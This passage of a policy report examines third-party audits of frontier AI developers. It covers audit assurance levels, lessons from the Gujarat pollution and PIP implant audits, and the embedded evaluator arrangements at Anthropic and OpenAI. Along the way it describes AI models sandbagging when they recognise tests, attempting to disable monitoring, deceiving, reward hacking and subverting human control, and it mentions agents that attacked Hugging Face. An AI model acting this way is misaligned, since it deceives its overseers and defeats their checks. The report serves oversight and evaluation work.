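| AAL-2 | Sees more private information and relies less on the company's statements | The findings also cover the main risks from the company as a whole | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
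| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | The findings depend little on the company's word, but serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks thoroughly enough to detect serious deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything material | Not yet feasible |

Therefore, no audit available today can rule out deception by a determined developer. An AAL-1 audit can find mistakes, omissions and contradictions, which account for most of the known overclaims. But if a developer gives the auditor invented records, the auditor may repeat the false claim and give it more authority.

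The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly into one level. It covers a company's internal controls and unredacted safety documents, as an AAL-2 audit might, but the Act lets the auditor decide how rigorously to test the company's claims.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want new releases and serious incidents to trigger extra reviews. A yearly audit finished in May 2026 would not have covered any of OpenAI's three releases between June and September.

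Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from a mandate. Even so, the contributors concede that the two highest levels are out of reach.

### Which misstatements an audit would find

An audit's value also depends on what is wrong with the report. The next table gives rough judgements for a compliance audit like the one in Illinois and for a deeper audit in which the auditor reruns tests with settings it chooses.

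| Fault in the developer's report | Compliance audit | Audit that reruns tests |
|---|---|---|
| The company never made an assessment it had promised | Would probably find it | Would probably find it |
| The public version is more reassuring than the private one | Would probably find it | Would probably find it |
| A bug in the test code lowered a score | Would find it only by reviewing the code | Would probably find it |
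| The test gave the model too few tokens or attempts | Would miss it if the company's framework allows such tests | Would probably find it |
| The model underperformed because it recognised the test | Would probably miss it | Might find it |
| The company invented its computing records | Would probably miss it | Would need records from a cloud or electricity company |

The first row describes what the Midas Project alleges about OpenAI's missing risk tiers. An auditor could ask for the assessments and find out within days whether they exist. The second row resembles METR's discovery that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI had sped up the company's research.

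Compliance audits are least effective when a developer honestly reports the results of poor tests, because a developer that promised only a brief hacking test complies by running one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria for this reason. The Illinois Act lets the auditor recommend ways for the company to improve its compliance, but it doesn't let the auditor replace a weak framework with a better one.

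### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment there. The state already required certain factories to be audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers will in Illinois.

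The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They randomly selected 233 factories for a new auditing system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of about 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were close to the engineers'.

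Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). The engineers' measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

These figures show how little a clean report was worth. If every factory that failed its audit really was over the limit, then the share of "clean" factories that were also over it was:

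(59 − 7) / (100 − 7) = 56 percent

A factory in the scheme had a 59 percent chance of a violation. For a factory with a clean audit, the chance was still 56 percent.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, and factories polluted as much as before, false clean reports would fall from 52 to about 10 per 100 factories. About 20 percent of clean reports would then be wrong, down from 56 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules, not from hiring more honest people.

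Factories responded by cutting their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

The experiment shows that outside auditors can be almost useless when the client chooses and pays them, and that better rules can fix much of the problem without replacing the auditors. Because it changed several things at once, it can't show how much each contributed.

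Some of those rules would work for AI. A second team could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests, just as the engineers measured the same chimneys again. If each false result has a 20 percent chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies n results gets away with all of them with probability 0.8^n. The chance that a re-check covers at least one false result is:

1 − 0.8^n

If a regulator reruns a random fifth of the tests in an audit, its chance of catching at least one false result is 20 percent when the audit contains one, 67 percent when it contains five and 89 percent when it contains ten. With only a few large developers to audit, the regulator would learn more by doing this in every audit than by repeating every fifth audit in full.

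Other parts are harder to copy. The engineers had a legal limit and an instrument to measure against it, but no instrument measures whether a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable. Re-checks work better for test scores and computing records than for overall judgements. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. If only three firms were qualified, each would return to the same developer every three years on average, and might not want to offend it.

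### Breast implants that passed their audits

Even an auditor with a good reputation can miss fraud if it checks procedures but not the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants throughout Europe with certification from TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. EU law required the certification, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland to provide it. The inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

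In 2010, French officials established that PIP had filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. A German patient later sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a product might not meet the requirements. So TÜV Rheinland could do much of what the law generally expected and still certify a dangerous product.

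The EU's current rules on medical devices require an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Illinois has no equivalent for AI. An AI auditor that reads a framework, interviews staff and confirms that a test took place could make the same kind of mistake as TÜV Rheinland if the company tested one model and released another. To avoid that, the auditor would have to check some raw test outputs and confirm which version of the model produced them.

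### Are there enough standards and auditors?

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that AB 1405 was premature. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told a legislative committee that AI auditing lacked objective standards and a way to judge auditors' quality, Citizen Portal reports. She said a register without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create the same confidence in AI.

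The comparison with accounting is only partly convincing, because accountants have detailed rules for what a correct financial statement looks like. But many checks on AI developers don't need a mature standard. An auditor can establish whether a company ran a test, reported every result and described the settings correctly, without having to decide how much risk is acceptable. Audits could start with these factual questions and take on the harder judgements as standards develop. SB 813 would help, since it directs the state to convene safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to identify standards.

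Being on a register also doesn't make an auditor competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. California's agency will have a similar power over the bodies it designates under SB 813, but developers don't have to use those bodies.

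The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. AI companies, evaluators and governments hire from the same pool of experts, who often move between them. Since working on the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one of its 13 authors has joined Anthropic and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, while one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. These moves aren't improper, but an auditor who might want a job with a developer has a reason not to upset it. The 12-month ban that California dropped from AB 1405 would have weakened that incentive, though it might also have discouraged some experts from becoming auditors.

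A mandate would attract people to the profession, because firms don't train auditors for work that nobody is required to buy. Illinois gave the industry about 18 months' notice, compared with more than four years under the abandoned California draft. Demand will be small at first, because only a few companies have both a frontier model and revenue above $500 million. The Assure Act would increase demand if it covers more companies. When good auditors are scarce, it would be better for them to examine the riskiest developers closely than to examine every developer superficially.

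### Who should pay the auditor?

Illinois and California's SB 813 both let a developer pay for its own audit, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rules out paying more for a favorable report, but an auditor that expects to earn $2 million a year from the developer still has a reason to be lenient, because it could lose the client.

Non-profit evaluators can depend on developers in other ways. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR also ran its analysis on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. None of this shows that the findings were biased, but METR would have struggled to do the same work without OpenAI's support, and OpenAI could offer less next time.

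Gujarat's solution was a central fund, and Illinois already has most of what it would need to set one up. Illinois law requires large frontier developers to share the cost of administering it by paying a fee to the state's emergency management agency. Lawmakers could add the cost of audits to that fee and have the agency choose the auditors. Developers would still pay for the audits, but auditors would not lose work for reporting unfavorable findings. The state would have to guard against a different bias, since officials may prefer auditors who don't embarrass the government.

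Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. In the meantime, they suggest mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers. Illinois requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest but has not adopted standard contracts or waiting periods.

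### Different rules in different states

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both of California's new laws, saying they would create a separate state system of audits and standards while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A company that had to satisfy a different auditor in every state would spend money on duplicate paperwork and leave its safety staff less time for other work.

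Lawyers disagree about how fragmented the rules are. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois substantially harmonised and says they are in practice a national standard because developers operate in all three states. The second view fits the texts better for now, since the three laws share most definitions and thresholds, though only Illinois requires audits.

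Two provisions should also limit duplication. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law that imposes equivalent or stricter audits. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports that companies prepared for similar requirements. The objection would be stronger if the Assure Act passed with rules that conflicted with Illinois's, so that one audit could not satisfy both states.

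Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both California laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. A federal mandate would end the fragmentation, but it would also end the audits in Illinois if it replaced the state laws with something weaker.

### Would audits protect the largest companies from competition?

A large company's support for regulation may raise the suspicion that it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more. Audits have a cost that doesn't shrink in proportion to the company. Suppose one costs $2 million, an invented figure:

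| Annual revenue | Audit cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $300 billion | 0.0007% |

A universal mandate could therefore drive small labs out of business. The Illinois law avoids this by exempting companies below a revenue threshold. A company just above the threshold would still pay about 0.4 percent of its revenue, a share 600 times as large as the biggest company's, but that is unlikely to stop it from competing. Staff time and delays could cost it more than the fee.

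For large developers, audits cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. A $2 million audit would be worth paying for if it lowered the chance of a $1 billion loss by 0.2 percentage points. Nobody knows whether audits of AI developers would achieve that, and they probably wouldn't if they worked as badly as Gujarat's old system.

The public would pay some of the cost too. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the 2025 version of the auditor register, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees should cover part of this, but it is a lot to spend on a list of auditors whom no developer has to hire, and the same money would pay for many repeat tests.

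### Lighter checks for small labs

None of the small labs' overclaims justifies a yearly audit of every small lab. Their errors were mostly in public benchmark scores, which outsiders can check cheaply if they have the right material. A more proportionate rule would apply only when a lab advertises a score, and would require it to publish:

- the test code and settings, including the number of attempts and any other models that helped;
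- the model's complete outputs, including failed runs;
- the exact version it tested, identified by a hash (a short code calculated from the file of weights, which changes if anyone alters them).

Publishing test files would take little extra work, because a lab that has run a test properly already has them. IQuestLab published much of this material voluntarily. If Reflection 70B's developers had published their test code with the first scores, others could have looked for the bug a month earlier.

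A lab that wants to keep its model private could let an independent tester run the benchmark, as Subquadratic eventually did with Appen. Repeating a test can cost thousands of dollars, as GPT-6 Astra's best runs on ARC-AGI-3 did. A startup with investors can afford that, but a hobbyist might not. A benchmark's organisers could spread the cost by re-running the tests behind a random sample of the scores labs submit.

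Reproducible code would not show whether a lab had swapped models or trained on the test questions, and a lab could still publish only the outputs of its best run. Tests of dangerous abilities need different treatment because publishing their questions and answers could help someone build a weapon.

Small labs might need closer checks if their claims are true. If a company fine-tunes a downloaded model and announces that it beats the leading models at finding software flaws, the company is either misleading its customers or distributing a powerful hacking tool. A regulator could respond by asking for a short independent test of that ability, with the safeguards switched off. The lab would have to withdraw the claim if it proved exaggerated, while a true claim would give the state early warning of a dangerous model that the compute thresholds had missed.

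## How much access do auditors need?

An outsider can often confirm a benchmark score with an ordinary customer account. An auditor needs access inside the company to confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that the reported training compute is right, or that the developer followed its own safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators internal access in 2026, on terms the companies can largely control. The European Commission can demand access by law, but mainly to models and documents.

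### The least access that can confirm each claim

| What the developer reports | Least access that can confirm it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score for a released model | The public interface and the test settings | The model may have trained on the answers |
| The tested model is the released one | The weights, or a fixed version that the auditor can identify | The software around the model may differ |
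| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without safeguards | The test may be too weak, or the model may underperform |
| The safety tests gave the stated results | Logs and full transcripts of every run | The developer may have hidden whole tests |
| The amount of training compute | Internal hardware logs and interviews with staff | The developer may have used another cluster |
| The company followed its framework | Internal records and interviews with staff | Employees may not know, or may not say |

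A developer gives up more secrecy with each step down the table, so it makes sense to ask only for the access needed to check the claim. An auditor checking a mathematics score doesn't need to read the company's internal messages.

Full transcripts are worth the extra trouble because a small sample can easily miss a fault. The EU's Code of Practice guarantees officials at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Suppose a broken tool stopped the model in 2 percent of the runs. The chance that five samples include at least one of those runs is:

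1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6 percent

If the tool failed in 10 percent of the runs, the chance would still be only 41 percent. An auditor with every transcript could search them all for the error.

### Which model is answering?

Before any of these checks, the auditor has to know which model it is testing. Artificial Analysis got better results from Reflection 70B's private interface than from the public files, but could not tell which model was producing them. An auditor using an interface sees only the text it returns, so the company behind it can run any model, change models overnight, or send only the hard questions to a stronger one. Odd wording in the answers may raise suspicion, as it did when users thought they were talking to Claude, but it doesn't prove a substitution.

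A cryptographic hash of a model's weights can identify the model without revealing it, and the hash changes if anyone alters the weights. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

An honest test would use the hash in three steps:

1. The developer calculates the hash of the weights and publishes it with the date, before or together with the scores.
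2. The auditor calculates the hash of the file on the test machine and goes ahead only if the two match.
3. Anyone who later downloads the weights, or inspects the servers that run the commercial service, repeats the calculation.

Shumer said the upload of Reflection 70B had gone wrong. If he had published a hash of the tested weights with the scores on 5 September, anyone who had downloaded the files could have checked in minutes whether they differed from those weights, as his explanation implied, or matched them, which would have refuted it. In October, anyone could also have used the hash to check whether Chaudhary was releasing the original model or, as one critic suspected, a replacement he had trained in the meantime.

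A published hash would not have shown which model was running behind the private interface, because a company can publish the hash of one model and serve another. To find out, an outsider would have had to load the file on a machine they controlled or watch Glaive AI load it on its own servers.

Hashes are also stricter than an auditor might want. Companies often store weights as less precise numbers to make a model cheaper to run. This changes the hash even if the answers barely change, so the developer would need to publish a hash for each version. The weights are only part of what produces a score, as OpenAI points out in its advice on third-party evaluations, so an auditor should also record hashes of the prompts, tools and test code.

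### What an auditor can learn inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A model can do serious damage while the company is using it internally, long before release. The attack on Hugging Face arose at that stage, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and no test of the model alone can reveal that.

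Some kinds of evidence about procedures are more useful than others. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The documents are usually the hardest to slant, since staff wrote them for other purposes. Written answers are self-reports. Interviews are in between, because an evaluator can ask questions the company did not expect and compare what different people remember.

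Even complete access leaves some questions about the model open. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 transcripts and finds no attempt to disable monitoring. If the model makes such an attempt in a share r of its tasks, the chance of seeing none is:

(1 − r)^10,000

That chance falls below 5 percent once r is more than about 3 in 10,000, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. A company that runs a million such tasks a day could still see 300 attempts a day. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test. Records of real use avoid some of that problem, but they cover only tasks the model has already done, and future tasks may differ.

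### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

METR publishes its own assessments. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto these assessments but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. These include customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

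Some of this work began before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. METR was studying the speed of Anthropic's research, but an auditor checking a compute total for a regulator would need much the same records.

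Anthropic does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic did give METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. But a team that works on the company's laptops and uses its tokens to analyse data depends on it operationally, at least to some extent.

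Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic answered part of the criticism by giving up the veto, but the point about revocation still stands. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though a bank cannot remove those examiners.

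### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, are narrower. Each of four organisations has its own task:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.
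- Transluce is reviewing whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz likens to contract work. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

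Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of the terms, and it states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and written arguments that the models are safe. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

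OpenAI restricts auditors' conversations with employees more than Anthropic does. Apollo Research's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

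Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is fair in one respect, because a passing remark may be wrong. But when Apollo relies on OpenAI's confirmation, the published finding is again the company's own report. Employees may also say less if they know a manager will hear about the conversation, and SB 53's whistleblower protection does not clearly cover remarks to an embedded assessor.

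Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, nearly four times what METR put into its autumn study at Anthropic. The extra time would help the team read transcripts, but it wouldn't make up for any document they aren't allowed to see.

### What the European Commission can demand

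Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Christoph explains that the Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about the company's internal tests and safeguards.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Commission under Article 92 |
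|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The Commission |
| Who sets the scope? | Anthropic, which grants roughly the access its own risk staff have | OpenAI and each assessor agree it; OpenAI decides on extensions | The Commission, within the limits of the Act |
| Who can withhold findings? | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
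| What happens if the company refuses access? | METR cannot compel it | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, and will publish the refusal | A fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the Commission can punish a refusal. If it finds that a company has broken the rules, it can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order a recall. So far, it has publicly gone no further than sending OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information.

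Article 92 also gives officials less access to the company than METR has. They can demand documents under Article 91, but according to Christoph, neither article includes a right to interview staff. To check a claim about compute or internal monitoring, the Commission would have to know which documents to ask for, whereas METR's staff can ask the company's employees in person.

### What redaction does to credibility

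METR's study of Anthropic's research speed is the clearest example so far of deep access followed by heavy redaction. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR used its right to disclose this and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly how much is missing, but they can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

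Redactions matter more when the evidence is hard to interpret. If the company had redacted a simple count, readers would only need to trust that METR had counted correctly. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently, and the redactions prevent outside experts from checking.

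Redaction can also bias what remains, even unintentionally, just as reporting only the most favourable tests would. Evidence that AI greatly speeds up Anthropic's research is alarming to the public, and it may also show competitors how to speed up their own. An employee who honestly removes whatever would help a rival will then remove mostly the alarming parts. METR guarded against this by seeing everything and stating its conclusions in its own words, so readers have to trust METR but not Anthropic's choice of what to print.

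Auditors can have deep access without heavy redaction of their reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The report covers the risk of AI agents acting against the companies that use them. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the lighter redaction, since a list of a model's misbehavior helps competitors less than a description of how the model speeds up research.

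An evaluator can also judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the full text and assessed the deletions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them. This check covers only what the company wrote in the full report, so the evaluator has to ask questions to learn facts the report omits. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

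OpenAI's terms go beyond redaction and bar Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will test at least one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental model versions, so the public would learn nothing from this pilot about the kind of model that caused the worst known incident. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but is not a public authority.

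*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that criminals could use. But when assessors find that a published safety claim is false, a delay leaves customers and officials relying on that claim.

### Are the companies right to keep secrets?

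Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, so companies have good reason to guard the weights closely. But this is a better reason to control auditors' access carefully than to refuse it. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work on the companies' premises, using the companies' equipment, and don't need to take away a copy of the model.

Limiting how much data can leave the evaluators' computers can also help protect the model's weights, because they are much larger than transcripts. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about 7,000 times as much as a transcript of 5 million tokens, which takes up about 20 megabytes. The leading models are probably much larger. If a company set the limit at one gigabyte a day, evaluators could take out 50 such transcripts daily, but a thief would need 140 days to smuggle out the weights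 of the 70-billion-parameter model.

Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because a person can remember a training method and take it to the next job. Evaluators can reduce this risk by limiting who knows what. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. These precautions make leaks less likely, but letting outsiders in still carries some risk, which grows with the number of evaluators.

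The worry about speeding up rivals is partly a safety argument, since faster competitors may leave everyone less time to make models safe. It is also the hardest argument for outsiders to test, because they would have to see the secret to judge how useful it is. The company benefits commercially from secrecy whether or not the argument is true. METR's right to say that a redaction is unjustified is therefore valuable, although METR may hesitate to use it against a company that can end the arrangement.

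Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to give auditors more access without giving competitors more information. A company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to share directly, though this would be a weak check if the audited company had built it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems.

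They also propose that auditors publish a shortened report and give the full one to the board, the executives and, in some cases, a regulator. Giving a regulator the full report would have helped after METR's study, because the British committee that asked for the full text has to accept Anthropic's reasons for withholding it. An official who had read the evidence could at least confirm that METR's conclusion follows from it, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

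Giving a regulator the full reports would replace trust in the company with trust in the regulator, which would need staff able to understand them. It would also put several competitors' secrets in one government office, which would attract spies. The regulator could reduce that danger by sending officials to read the reports at each company instead of keeping copies.
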